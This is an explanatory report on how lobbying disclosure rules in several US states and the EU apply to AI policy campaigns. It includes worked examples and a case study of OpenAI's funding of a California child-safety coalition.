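In 2016 New York also passed two provisions to identify donors less directly connected to lobbying. One required charities that supported lobbying by a 501(c)(4) to disclose their own donors. The other required a 501(c)(4) that spent more than $10,000 a year on public communications about legislation or government policy to name its donors, even if it never asked the public to call anyone. This second provision would have covered advertisements of the kind that Build American AI buys. A federal judge in Manhattan struck down both provisions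 in 2019 for violating the First Amendment. The source-of-funding rule in the lobbying law was not part of the case and remains in force.

### Colorado and Texas

Colorado has no money threshold for professional lobbyists, so anyone a client pays to lobby must register with the secretary of state, even for one meeting. The statute defines lobbying as communicating with officials or "soliciting others to communicate" with them, so a paid campaign to generate phone calls to officials counts as lobbying.

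Colorado's main advantage for readers is that lobbyists' monthly reports must state whether the client supports, opposes, wants to amend or is only monitoring a bill. While the legislature is in session, lobbyists have 72 hours to report a new client or a new bill. Someone following the state's AI law could learn which companies were working against a proposed change while there was still time to act on it. Federal and California filings list the bill but not the client's position, and they arrive weeks or months later.

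Texas is closer to the federal approach because it considers time as well as money. A person must register if their pay for direct communication with officials in a calendar quarter exceeds a threshold, which the Texas Ethics Commission adjusts for inflation. But a person who spends no more than 40 hours in the quarter on lobbying, including preparation, is exempt from that test. A former legislator charging $1,000 an hour could therefore earn $40,000 a quarter lobbying for an AI company without registering.

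Texas also puts the disclosure duty on lobbyists, not their clients. Registered lobbyists name each client and report their pay in ranges. They must also report spending on mass media that urges people to support or oppose legislation. A company that buys such advertisements itself and has no registered lobbyist reports nothing.

### One consultant in four states

Suppose an AI developer hires a self-employed consultant from January to March for $8,000 a month. She charges $200 an hour, so she works 120 hours. In January she spends 15 hours preparing for and holding meetings with two legislators about an AI bill. She spends another 60 hours drafting amendments and 45 hours overseeing an advertising campaign. The developer pays an agency $30,000 for the advertisements, which urge residents to call their legislators. The developer does no other lobbying in the state.

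| State | Does she have to register? | Who reports the advertising? | What is public about the payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Yes, because she earned $3,000 for direct communication in January | The developer, which must name the agency | The developer's own report, as well as hers |
| New York | Yes, because she earned more than $5,000 in the year | The developer | The developer's own report, as well as hers |
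| Colorado | Yes, because a client paid her to lobby | She does, at least for money that she handles | The developer's name and its position on the bill |
| Texas | Only if the drafting was preparation for her meetings | Nobody, unless she is registered and the spending is hers | The developer's name and her pay in a range, if she registers |

The Texas result depends on the purpose of the 60 hours of drafting. If she wrote the amendments to hand to the legislators she met, she spent 75 hours on lobbying and must register. If she wrote them for the developer's executives to use, only 15 hours count, which is well under the limit, and the whole campaign could leave no public record.

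If the bill had been in Congress, she would have had to register in either case, because drafting for the client's other contacts also counts under the LDA. Lobbying activities would have taken up 62.5 percent of her time. But no federal lobbying report would have included the $30,000 for advertising.

Changing her client would make the biggest difference in New York. If a new nonprofit hired her solely to fight the bill, and three AI companies each gave it $50,000 for that purpose, the nonprofit would have to disclose their names and the amounts. If the companies called the same payments membership dues, it might list each company's contribution as $0.

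### Reading the filings on AI bills

California's filings on AI legislation are easiest to find by bill number, which lobbyist employers list in their quarterly reports. SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of the largest AI models, drew heavy lobbying before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law a year later. OpenAI and Meta publicly opposed SB 1047, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, co-sponsored it. Both sides need only write "SB 1047" on the state's forms, without stating a position. Their positions appear in their letters and in legislative staff's analyses for committee hearings, which list supporters and opponents.

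California also reuses bill numbers in every two-year session. In the session before the AI bill, SB 53 was about storing guns, so a search for "SB 53" without a date limit will mix the two bills.

California's lobbying reports, like federal ones, don't break down fees by bill, so a figure for "spending on SB 53" is an estimate unless the filer lobbied on nothing else.

Finding the reported lobbying on New York's RAISE Act requires searching more than one bill number. The Senate and Assembly versions were S6953 and A6453, and a lobbyist might report only one. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year, so lobbying on the amendments could appear under a third number. Unlike federal filers, New York lobbyists must report whom they lobbied, so a reader may be able to see whether a firm approached one of the act's sponsors.

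These records also omit much of the spending related to the act. Leading the Future's spending against Alex Bores, the act's Assembly sponsor, appears in federal election filings. A company's lobbying total can also cover several issues. Instacart spent $2 million lobbying in New York in 2025, on subjects that City & State says included delivery fees, drivers' pay and bans on algorithmic pricing. That total doesn't show how much it spent on algorithmic pricing.

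### Enforcement and recent changes

State regulators impose penalties more often than federal ones do, mostly for lateness. Burns and Genger, lawyers who advise on these rules, report in *The Price of Tardiness* that New York assessed 1,316 late fees or fines against lobbyists and clients in 2025. They warn that a client who forgets a handful of filings can owe tens of thousands of dollars in a year. In California, an early 2026 FPPC update reported fines of $320 for a union and $300 for the talent agency Creative Artists Agency, each for one late report. The next quarter's update listed no significant lobbying cases.

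California requires filers to keep records for five years and to document how they divide any payment between lobbying and other work, so investigators have something to examine. Federal guidance only recommends keeping records. Under either system, the regulator has no list of people who should have registered but didn't.

New York's regulator, the Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government, could not work normally for much of its early years. Former governor Andrew Cuomo sued to stop it from pursuing a case against him, arguing that its structure violated the state constitution. A court agreed in September 2023, but the state's highest court reversed that ruling in February 2025. Between the two rulings, the commission could only partly use its powers to investigate and enforce, its executive director told legislators in *Written Testimony of Sanford N. Berland* (Berland, 2026). The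 RAISE Act's sponsors introduced the bill shortly after the commission won.

The commission still had five of its 68 posts vacant in February 2026, including one for an auditor of lobbying filings. Berland also said the search system is at times so slow that the public can't use it for hours. Finishing the system as originally designed would have cost $2.9 million, and he asked for $750,000 to help replace it. According to MultiState's *2026 State Effective Dates*, the legislature has since raised the registration fee to $250 a year and authorized a $25-a-day penalty for lobbyists who miss their training, starting with the 2027–28 registration period. Neither change affects who must disclose or what they must report.

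California is replacing its filing database, Cal-Access, which is more than 25 years old and crashes periodically. Bainbridge and Boyd (2026) told the FPPC's commissioners in *Prenotice Discussion of Proposed Amendments to Regulations in Response to Statutory Changes* that the new system was due to start in mid-November 2026. All state lobbying filers will have to report electronically, including small ones that could previously use paper, so searches should miss fewer of them. FPPC staff also proposed adding members' email addresses to coalition reports.

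Two California bills from 2026 deal more directly with hidden campaigns. Governor Newsom signed one of them, AB 1736, in July, and it takes effect in January 2027. State law already forbids lobbyists and lobbying firms to create "a fictitious appearance of public favor or disfavor" for a bill, or to write to officials in the name of an invented person. AB 1736 extends the ban to companies that employ lobbyists or hire lobbying firms. An AI company with a lobbyist in Sacramento would break the law if it used a chatbot to send legislators letters from constituents who don't exist. The ban doesn't seem to cover a group that only buys advertising, because such a group is a $5,000 filer, not a lobbyist employer.

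California already requires influencers to disclose when a political committee pays them to post about a candidate or ballot measure, but there are no fines for ignoring the rule. AB 1130, which both houses had passed by September 2026, would make the influencer and the committee jointly liable for penalties. The bill covers only elections, so if SM4 paid an influencer $5,000 to attack a bill in the legislature, the influencer would have no duty under AB 1130 to mention the payment.

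## The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition

In 2026 OpenAI paid for a California campaign on chatbots and child safety. The campaign began as a ballot measure and then shifted to trying to influence the Legislature, and different disclosure rules cover the two activities. State records named OpenAI as the sponsor from January, but some child safety groups let the campaign use their names without knowing that OpenAI was behind it.

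### From a vetoed bill to rival ballot measures

The dispute started with AB 1064, a 2025 bill that would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or hold sexually explicit conversations. Its sponsor was Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews media for families and campaigns for online child safety. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October. Common Sense Media blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in its press release *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025).

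Only California's ordinary lobbying rules applied at this stage, so a company's quarterly report would list AB 1064 but not the company's position on it.

Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure to let voters adopt the rules, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. CalMatters (2026) reported that OpenAI's version largely reflected existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned children from some AI systems. Under both texts, the measure with more "yes" votes would win. In California, an initiative's official proponents are individual voters, who submit the text to the attorney general for publication. The public can then see the text and the proponents' names, but not who is paying for the campaign.

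### The merger and the $10 million

On January 9, 2026, the two organizations dropped their rival measures and announced a joint one, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. It would require companies to check whether users are children, ban advertising aimed at children, and require independent safety audits. The attorney general would enforce the rules. Jim Steyer, Common Sense Media's chief executive, said that competing measures would confuse voters (Common Sense Media, 2026). OpenAI's Chris Lehane told KQED that the partnership appealed to the company because Common Sense Media has credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents. OpenAI was then facing lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had driven users to suicide.

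OpenAI's support for the measure was public from the day of the announcement. The Wall Street Journal reported that month that the company had pledged $10 million, according to Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*. MEXC's *OpenAI backs child safety group's AI ballot fight* gives the figure as at least $10 million and attributes it to two people who knew about the arrangement. This figure is a pledge, so the amount OpenAI paid may differ. California counts a pledge as a contribution only if it is legally enforceable, so a donor can make an informal pledge without reporting it.

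### How California identifies the money behind a measure

Three OpenAI lawyers formed a committee for the campaign on January 8, the day before the announcement, according to *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit* (Zukas, 2026). This blog post, which summarizes an investigation by The San Francisco Standard, deserves some caution because it was published by a VPN company with something to sell, but the same date appears on a form that OpenAI later sent to the state.

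Under California's Political Reform Act, a group that raises $2,000 or more in a calendar year to qualify or pass a ballot measure becomes a committee. It has ten days to file a statement of organization naming its treasurer and principal officers. It must report contributions of $5,000 or more within ten business days and, in the 90 days before the election, contributions of $1,000 or more within 24 hours. It also files regular statements that itemize its donors and the firms it pays. The law does not limit how much a company can give.

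A donor that provides at least 80 percent of a committee's money, or sets its policy on raising or spending money, is a sponsor, and the committee's legal name must include the sponsor's name. If several sponsors belong to an identifiable group, the name can include a term for the group instead. Advertisements for the measure must name the committee and up to three of its largest donors that gave $50,000 or more. Voters asked to sign a petition for the measure have a right to similar information.

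The naming rule worked in this case. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which an executive signed on January 22, names the committee "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI and Child Safety A". The form runs out of space there, and the last word is probably "Advocates". Anyone who looked up the committee with the Secretary of State could have learned of OpenAI's sponsorship almost ten weeks before the Standard published its story.

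California uses this form to identify the owners of a limited liability company that sponsors a committee, so that donors can't hide behind a company set up for the purpose. OpenAI's answers trace its ownership to its parent, OpenAI Global, LLC, and from there to Microsoft and OAI Corporation. The form also shows that the parent invested $61 billion in OpenAI on December 30, 2025, which was not a gift to the campaign. It doesn't show how much OpenAI gave the committee, which belongs in the committee's own contribution reports.

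### The February emails

Technology, child safety and civil society groups objected to the measure in a February 4 letter to the chairs of four legislative committees, published by Common Cause (2026). They argued that the measure protected children only against "severe harms" and would shield AI companies from liability for emotional distress, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. John Bennett, whose group helped organize the letter, also objected that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without the advocates he had previously worked with. Common Sense Media did not address these points directly, but replied that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it.

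Meanwhile, the campaign was emailing child safety groups to ask for support. According to Zukas, the emails described the initiative as "sponsored by Common Sense", and OpenAI's name appeared only in small print on an attached flyer. The description was accurate in that Common Sense Media had written the measure, but a reader who didn't open the attachment would have had no reason to suspect that OpenAI was involved.

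The law required the small print because a flyer for a ballot measure is an advertisement, which must identify the committee and its main funder. The accompanying email may not have been an advertisement, because the rule covers general or public communications and a message to one nonprofit's director looks more like private correspondence.

### The March launch

After the criticism, OpenAI and Common Sense Media halted the ballot effort and turned to the Legislature. The committee's public affairs firms wrote to groups again in March, this time asking them to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety". Zukas reports that OpenAI's name no longer appeared even in the small print. This may be because the advertising rule covers ballot measures but not lists of principles.

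OpenAI had not fully withdrawn the initiative, however. That month, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined other organizations in urging it to do so. They argued that the initiative would limit families' ability to sue and set a precedent for companies to write the rules that govern them.

The coalition launched publicly on March 17 with 14 member organizations. Neither its homepage nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. NBC Bay Area did report that OpenAI was "joining forces" with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. But a viewer could easily have concluded that the coalition already existed and that OpenAI joined later.

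State records now listed the company that sponsored the coalition, while the coalition's website listed the nonprofits that endorsed it.

California's lobbying rules would not necessarily have closed this gap, because the March emails asked nonprofits to endorse principles, not to contact officials about a bill. The state's rule on lobbying coalitions probably didn't apply either, since the 14 organizations appear to have contributed their names but no money. The committee would still have had to report OpenAI's payments under campaign law, because committees must keep filing until they formally close.

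### What the Standard found

The Standard's investigation, published at the start of April, reported that OpenAI funded the coalition entirely and that several people who supported it didn't know this. Two of the 14 member organizations resigned. A third said it first learned of the connection when the Standard called.

Josh Golin, who runs the child safety group Fairplay, declined to join after learning that OpenAI was involved. "I don't want OpenAI to write their own rules," he told the Standard, according to Wilkins, in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*. The unnamed leader of another nonprofit described the emails as "pretty misleading" but stopped short of calling them lies. The emails also named Assembly members whose offices were supposedly working with the coalition. Those members told the Standard that they had not discussed any bill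 with the coalition.

Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, reviewed the website and said it met the "classic definition of astroturfing", meaning a paid campaign that looks like spontaneous public support. Gizmodo asked OpenAI about its role but had received no reply by publication. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* also reported that the company had not responded.

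Some coverage overstated the facts. The headline on Wilkins's article suggests that OpenAI was secretly funding the nonprofits' own work, but the money went to the coalition that was asking for their endorsements. The Wall Street Journal had reported the $10 million in January, before IBTimes UK called it "secret" in a headline.

### The bill that became law

The campaign's subject entered law through SB 1119, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla. In *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis for a July 1 hearing, staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill sought to build on the framework proposed in the initiative. The bill kept the initiative's main elements, including age checks, audits and parental controls.

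The version the committee considered also addressed some of the February objections. It required companies to guard against severe emotional harm, and it let families sue for damages. Common Sense Media supported it, as did Bennett's group, the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which had helped lead the opposition to the ballot measure. TechNet and the American Innovators Network opposed it unless legislators amended it.

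Neither OpenAI nor the coalition was on the committee's lists of supporters and opponents. These lists show who sent the committee a formal position, so a company can lobby on a bill without appearing there. OpenAI declared its support later, in a letter to Newsom on August 28, three days before the Assembly passed the bill (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026). In the letter, OpenAI (2026) did not mention the coalition but took some credit for the bill, citing its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act". Ann O'Leary, the vice president who signed the letter, had also signed the January form that named the company as the committee's sponsor.

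The letter hints that OpenAI cared about chatbots' ability to remember conversations. The July version would have required chatbots to delete children's conversations within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to let the chatbot remember them. OpenAI praised policymakers for seeking to preserve "responsible uses of memory", which suggests that legislators had relaxed this requirement since July. Lobbying reports can't show whether OpenAI asked for any such change.

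Newsom signed SB 1119 on September 10, along with 12 other bills on children's online safety. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires companies to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026).

### Illegal, undisclosed or unclear

Accounts of this campaign often run together three accusations, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

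There is little evidence that the funding was illegal, and none of the coverage identifies a law that OpenAI broke. The company could give a ballot measure committee as much as it liked, and the committee included OpenAI's name in its own, as the law requires. It is less clear whether the website complied. It shared a name with an initiative that critics were still asking OpenAI to withdraw, so if it promoted that initiative, the state could have treated it as an advertisement that had to name the main funder, but the rule probably didn't apply if it promoted only general principles. The committee's contribution reports would show whether it reported every payment on time.

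OpenAI announced its support for the measure on January 9, and its sponsorship of the committee was on file with the state that month, so the claim that the funding was undisclosed is wrong about the public record. The coalition's website and its March emails, however, did not disclose the funding.

Some critics considered it important that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also chairs World, a company that sells an age verification product and could gain customers from a law requiring age checks. Campaign filings do not show this connection because they identify donors but not the other business interests of donors' executives. IBTimes UK noted that there was no evidence of wrongdoing.

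The third accusation, that the campaign didn't make OpenAI's role plain to the people it asked for support, has the best evidence. That evidence comes largely from one newspaper's interviews, some of them anonymous, but two organizations resigned over what they learned. OpenAI could fairly answer that its partnership with Common Sense Media had been in the news, and that Golin found out. The other 12 members may have known about OpenAI or not have minded. But a small nonprofit that receives an invitation from what looks like a fellow child safety group has little reason to search the Secretary of State's database first.

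California law gave those nonprofits no right to be told who was funding the coalition. A committee has to report its sponsor to the state and name its main funders in its advertisements, but it doesn't have to tell the organizations it recruits. If the coalition had hired a firm to lobby Congress, federal law would have required the firm to list OpenAI as an affiliated organization on its registration form, but the nonprofits would still have had to look up the form themselves.

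## Consultants, clients and coalitions in the EU Transparency Register

If OpenAI had built its child safety coalition to influence EU law instead of California law, EU rules would have counted the work as lobbying from the first email asking a nonprofit for support. But the coalition could have stayed off the Transparency Register unless it wanted the access that EU institutions reserve for registered organizations.

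### What counts as lobbying in Brussels

The *Interinstitutional Agreement of 20 May 2021*, signed by the European Parliament, the Commission and the Council (where national governments vote on EU laws), sets the Register's scope. The Register covers activities carried out "with the objective of influencing" EU policy, legislation or decision-making. The agreement's examples include meetings, consultations, communication campaigns, platforms, networks, grassroots initiatives, and the preparation of position papers, amendments, opinion polls, open letters and research.

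The agreement therefore covers advertising aimed at the public, which the LDA leaves out. It has no minimum number of contacts, no 20 percent test and no money threshold, and it applies to attempts to influence junior as well as senior officials. The former Senate committee director who stayed under the LDA's limit by coaching executives for press interviews would become an "interest representative" in Brussels as soon as she drafted an amendment for her client.

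The exemptions are fairly narrow. Lawyers aren't counted as lobbying when they advise an AI company on how to comply with the AI Act or represent it in a dispute with a regulator. Answering an institution's direct and specific request for facts, data or expertise doesn't count either, nor do spontaneous or purely social meetings. Individuals are exempt if they act in a strictly personal capacity and not together with others.

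The agreement also exempts some bodies regardless of their activities, including national and local authorities in the EU, intergovernmental organizations, political parties and churches. Non-EU governments are exempt only when they lobby directly. Japan's embassy could lobby on the AI Act without falling under the agreement, but a consultancy that Japan hired to do so would be covered.

### Registration in exchange for access

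The agreement's title calls the Register "mandatory", but registration is required only for some forms of access, as the Register officials Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel explain in *Transparency in European Public Affairs* (2025). Each institution sets its own conditions.

| Institution | Only registered organizations can | Unregistered organizations can still |
|---|---|---|
| Commission | Meet commissioners, their advisers or any manager; represent an interest on an expert group | Meet staff below management level |
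| Council | Meet the top officials of its secretariat; attend its thematic briefings; speak at its public events | Meet other staff, if those staff and their managers consider it appropriate |
| Parliament | Hold passes to its buildings; speak at or co-host events there; take part in members' cross-party groups; meet managers on its staff | Meet members of the Parliament |

These conditions have become stricter. When the Parliament approved the agreement in 2021, it regretted that they covered only the most senior staff and wanted them to apply from heads of unit upward, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's procedures. The Commission and the Parliament have since made that change for their own staff. The Parliament also asked for a register based on a binding EU law, but no such law exists yet.

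The new conditions seem to have greatly increased registrations. *Who really has the EU's ear?* (Kergueno, 2026), an analysis for the campaign group Transparency International EU, reports that 4,112 organizations joined the Register in 2025, compared with hundreds a year for most of the previous decade. Kergueno attributes most of the rise to the new rules, including one that since December 2024 has barred more than 1,400 Commission officials from meeting unregistered lobbyists. On April 27, 2026, the Register had 17,269 organizations from 140 countries. Companies and business associations made up 47 percent of them, and nonprofits 27 percent.

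Many of the newcomers were probably lobbying before, so the figures show that a ban on meetings leads organizations that want meetings to register. They provide little evidence about organizations that only buy advertisements or write papers for others. Members of the Parliament, who vote on the laws, are the most important exception to the ban. They must publish their scheduled meetings with lobbyists, but the rules only recommend that those lobbyists be registered.

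### What each organization declares

Every registrant lists its goals, its members and affiliations, the EU proposals it targets, and an estimate of its lobbying staff in full-time equivalents. It names the person legally responsible for it and the person in charge of EU relations, and the Register automatically adds the names of anyone with a pass to the Parliament. The registrant's other lobbyists can remain anonymous, so the LDA requires more here.

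Financial disclosure depends on whose interests the organization represents, and the EU Transparency Register's *Documents* page has a separate form for each of three cases.

An intermediary, such as a consultancy or law firm, names its clients, indicates which EU proposals or policies it worked on for each, and reports its lobbying income from each in a band. The bands are narrow for small sums, such as €10,000 to €24,999, and €100,000 wide from €100,000 to €1 million. Above that, the form shows only that the client paid at least €1 million.

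Companies and trade associations report their estimated total annual lobbying costs, including payments to intermediaries, as a band. They also name each intermediary and report a band for its fees. Readers therefore have two records of the same contract, as in California and New York.

Organizations that don't represent commercial interests, such as charities and think tanks, report their total budget and main types of funding. They must name anyone who contributed more than €10,000 and more than 10 percent of the budget, and state the amount. A wealthy person who paid for half of an AI campaign would therefore be easier to find in the EU's Register than in American tax returns or federal lobbying filings.

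But if ten donors each gave exactly 10 percent of an organization's budget, none would appear on the form. If the budget were €10 million, each would have given €1 million.

The Register also discloses spending late. All these sums cover the last closed financial year, and registrants list newer clients and intermediaries by name only. If an AI company whose financial year is the calendar year hired a consultancy in January 2026 to lobby on the amendments to the AI Act, its entry would name the consultancy in 2026 but would not have to show the fee band until 2027, after legislators had adopted the amendments.

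### When two entries should match

The client and the consultancy both report, so a reader can check one entry against the other, but honest entries can still differ if the two have different financial years. For example, an AI developer might pay a Brussels consultancy €10,000 a month from January 2025 to lobby on the AI Act. If the consultancy's financial year ends in June and the developer's in December, the entries they update in February 2026 would cover different periods.

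| | Consultancy's entry | Developer's entry |
|---|---|---|
| Names the other party | Yes | Yes |
| Last closed financial year | July 2024 to June 2025 | January to December 2025 |
| Payments in that year | €60,000 | €120,000 |
| Declared band | €50,000–99,999 | €100,000–199,999 |

Both entries are accurate, and they show the same client relationship but different amounts. Entries can also match when the underlying amounts differ. If the consultancy's figure were €105,000 and the developer's €195,000, both would tick the same band, and nobody could see the €90,000 gap.

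A missing name is better evidence of a mistake than the two parties reporting different bands, because the Register's code of conduct requires both parties to such a contract to register and to publish the relationship. If the consultancy lists the developer but the developer doesn't list the consultancy, one of them has probably made an error or let its entry go out of date.

### A contractor in Brussels

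TechNet advertised for a "behind-the-scenes" contractor. Suppose a Brussels trade association pays a self-employed specialist €12,000 a month for similar work, marking up AI legislation with the changes its members want, and she never speaks to an official. If she did the same work on bills in Congress, she would not be a lobbyist under the LDA.

Under the 2021 agreement, preparing amendments is itself a covered activity, and anyone who carries out covered activities to advance a client's interests is an intermediary. On a plain reading, that includes the consultant. If the association is registered, it must ensure that she is registered too, and list her with her fee for the year, in the €100,000 to €199,999 band.

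The association might point to a different clause in the code of conduct, which lets registrants outsource "certain tasks" to unregistered third parties who meet equivalent ethical standards. The agreement doesn't explain how to tell such a task from an intermediary's work. The clause would have no purpose if everyone who helped with a campaign had to register, so it presumably covers people like printers, translators and survey firms. A specialist who rewrites a bill for her client does much more than that, but an association that wanted to leave her out could argue that the clause covers her too.

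On either reading, her pay belongs in the association's total costs. The agreement also avoids the LDA's difficulty with staffing-agency workers, at least for headcounts, because it covers "persons involved" in lobbying rather than employees. If neither she nor the association is registered, the Register contains nothing about the work.

### An unregistered coalition

The agreement treats informal groups and networks as interest representatives, so it can cover a coalition that has no legal form. Americans for Practical AI, the invented coalition of three companies, could open a Brussels branch, buy advertisements against the AI Act, publish an open letter and meet members of the European Parliament (MEPs). The agreement would cover this advocacy, but the branch could do all of it without registering. The MEPs would have to publish notices of the meetings, but these might give little more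 than the coalition's name.

The branch would have to register before meeting a Commission head of unit. Its entry would list all three companies as members, whereas the LDA form would name only the model developer. But an association that promotes its members' interests declares its costs as a single band, so readers would not learn that the developer paid 90 percent, which they would learn under California's rules.

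If the branch registered as a body without commercial interests, it would have to name the developer and give the amount, but it would not have to report the cloud provider's contribution, because 9 percent of the budget is below the threshold. However, three technology companies would have trouble defending that category. The child safety coalition that OpenAI funded might fit the category better, since its public members were nonprofits, and the entry would then show that OpenAI had paid for everything.

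Even so, the nonprofits that received the coalition's emails would have had to look it up. The code of conduct requires registrants to say whom they represent when they deal with EU institutions, but not when they recruit other groups.

Companies can also lobby through a coalition without registering themselves. The agreement attributes a member's activities to an association when the member acts exclusively on the association's behalf. An executive of the model developer could meet a commissioner as the coalition's representative, and the official record might show only the coalition.

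### How much the digital industry spends

The best-known figures on technology lobbying in Brussels come from Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate influence. They have added up the industry's declared costs every two years since 2021, when their report *The Lobby Network* (2021) put the total at €97 million. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) put it at €113 million, from 651 companies and business associations.

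Major digital companies' spending on EU lobbying had reached €151 million by October 2025, up 33.6 percent in two years (Stieffatre, 2025, *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation*). Meta declared €10 million, and Microsoft and Apple €7 million each. Stieffatre attributes part of the growth to AI companies that had recently arrived in Brussels, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral.

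The totals are calculated from cost bands, and *Sharp rise in lobbying expenditure* describes the calculation as conservative. That makes an exaggerated total less likely, but the highest band has no upper limit. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* puts Meta's budget "above €10 million", which is as precise as the form allows, so Meta's entry could stay the same even if its spending doubled.

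The €151 million covers lobbying on every subject, from consumer law to telecommunications, not just AI, and most entries in 2025 would have described the previous year's spending. Some of the growth may also come from better disclosure, because the Commission's stricter rules on meetings began during those two years, and companies that had been lobbying unregistered would have added to the total by signing up.

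Some registrants also badly misreport their own costs. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The EU's lobby league table* (2025) examined 175 organizations that declared €1 million or more, and judged at least 12 of those entries to be over-reported because they were implausibly high. Under-reporting is harder to spot from outside, since a low figure from a large company can be mistaken for a sign that its Brussels office is small.

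Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Big Business Spends More on Lobbying Than Ever* (2026) puts the technology sector's lobbying spending at €73 million. It counts only organizations with budgets of at least €1 million, so the smaller figure doesn't mean that spending fell. On the same measure, finance spent €66.75 million and energy €52 million.

### Who meets whom

Readers may learn more from records of meetings than from the spending bands. Commissioners, their advisers and Commission managers must publish their meetings with lobbyists, and the minutes within two weeks. Unlike an LD-2, these records can show which company met which senior official and when, and perhaps what the company asked for.

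Kergueno counted 27,523 Commission meetings between December 2024 and late April 2026, more than in the entire previous five-year term. Just 500 organizations accounted for 47 percent of them, and nonprofits attended only 16 percent. An analysis by the news service Table.Media, summarized by the lobbying nonprofit The Good Lobby (2026), found that nonprofits also had a 16 percent share of meetings with commissioners' own offices, compared with 40 percent for individual companies and 29 percent for trade associations.

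Digital Watch reports that technology companies had 146 declared meetings in the first half of 2025, with a growing focus on AI. It also reports that their lobbying staff was equivalent to 890 full-time jobs and that 437 lobbyists held passes to the Parliament. A ratio of jobs to passes would be misleading, because a pass holder who spends a quarter of her time on lobbying counts as one person but only a quarter of a job.

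The Parliament's records are harder to use. Members have logged 63,518 meetings since June 2024, but only just over half of them enter an organization's official Register name. Transparency International's EU office appears under at least three names. Anyone counting an AI company's meetings on amendments to the AI Act would have to search for every variation of its name, and would still miss meetings its trade associations held for it.

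Meeting records also can't show whether the lobbying worked. The Commission's proposals to simplify its digital laws, known as the Digital Omnibus, followed an industry campaign for a "pause" in the AI Act. According to an analysis carried in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, the Commission adopted messages from Google, Microsoft, Meta and their associations. The similarities are evidence that the two sides agreed, but the Commission had already made "competitiveness" a priority, and companies tend to choose arguments that officials want to hear.

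### Consultants who worked for the Commission

The case that drew the most criticism involved consultants working for the Commission. The AI Act relies on a voluntary code of practice to explain how developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, can comply with the Act. In September 2024 the Commission appointed 13 experts to draft the code. Its AI Office also hired three organizations to support the work: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera, and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank.

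Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl, found that Wavestone, Intellera and CEPS all had ties to companies the code would regulate. Microsoft chose Wavestone in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot AI assistant, and gave it a partner award at the end of 2024, while Wavestone was working on the code. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which called itself a "key partner" of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. CEPS's corporate members, which pay €15,000 to €30,000 a year, included Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

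According to insiders, the consultants organized meetings, handled communications, collected questions, and reviewed or summarized written comments that would inform the code. They did not write the code itself, but someone who summarizes hundreds of comments can affect which ones the drafters notice. The investigation is about the risk that the consultants could favor someone, and doesn't show that they did.

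About a month after publishing these findings in spring 2025, the two groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. According to Kroet in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that the Commission should have rejected the bid. The Commission's tender barred bidders with conflicting interests that could harm their performance of the contract. EU financial rules contain a similar test, but it leaves room for judgment. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He thought the arrangement could be politically problematic without being illegal, and wanted to know whether the consultants had declared their ties.

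That question remains open. The Commission and its AI Office had not replied to the investigators before publication. Wavestone cited its customers' privacy, and the other two did not respond. The Commission denied a related claim that technology companies had more access to the drafting than others, but Kroet reported no reply from it about the consultants.

The complaint doesn't seem to have led to a finding. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* (2026) describes three continuing inquiries on AI, including one on possible gaps between the AI Act and the code, but none on the consultants' contract. The Ombudsman may have closed the complaint or declined to open an inquiry. The code came out in July 2025, so a later decision could have criticized the contract but not undone the consultants' work.

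Earlier cases show that the Ombudsman and the Commission can take such conflicts seriously. After the Commission paid the investment manager BlackRock for a study in an area where it had business interests, the European Ombudsman concluded in 2020 that officials could have checked more carefully, but that the main fault lay in procurement law. EU legislators later tightened the rules on bidders with professional conflicts, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ethics standards in the EU administration*. In a 2023 case, the Commission ended a consultancy's contract for a study of merger policy because readers might see the result as biased (European Ombudsman (2023)). Both firms were writing the policy studies themselves, so the harm was more obvious than in the complaint about the code, though that complaint had the tighter rules behind it.

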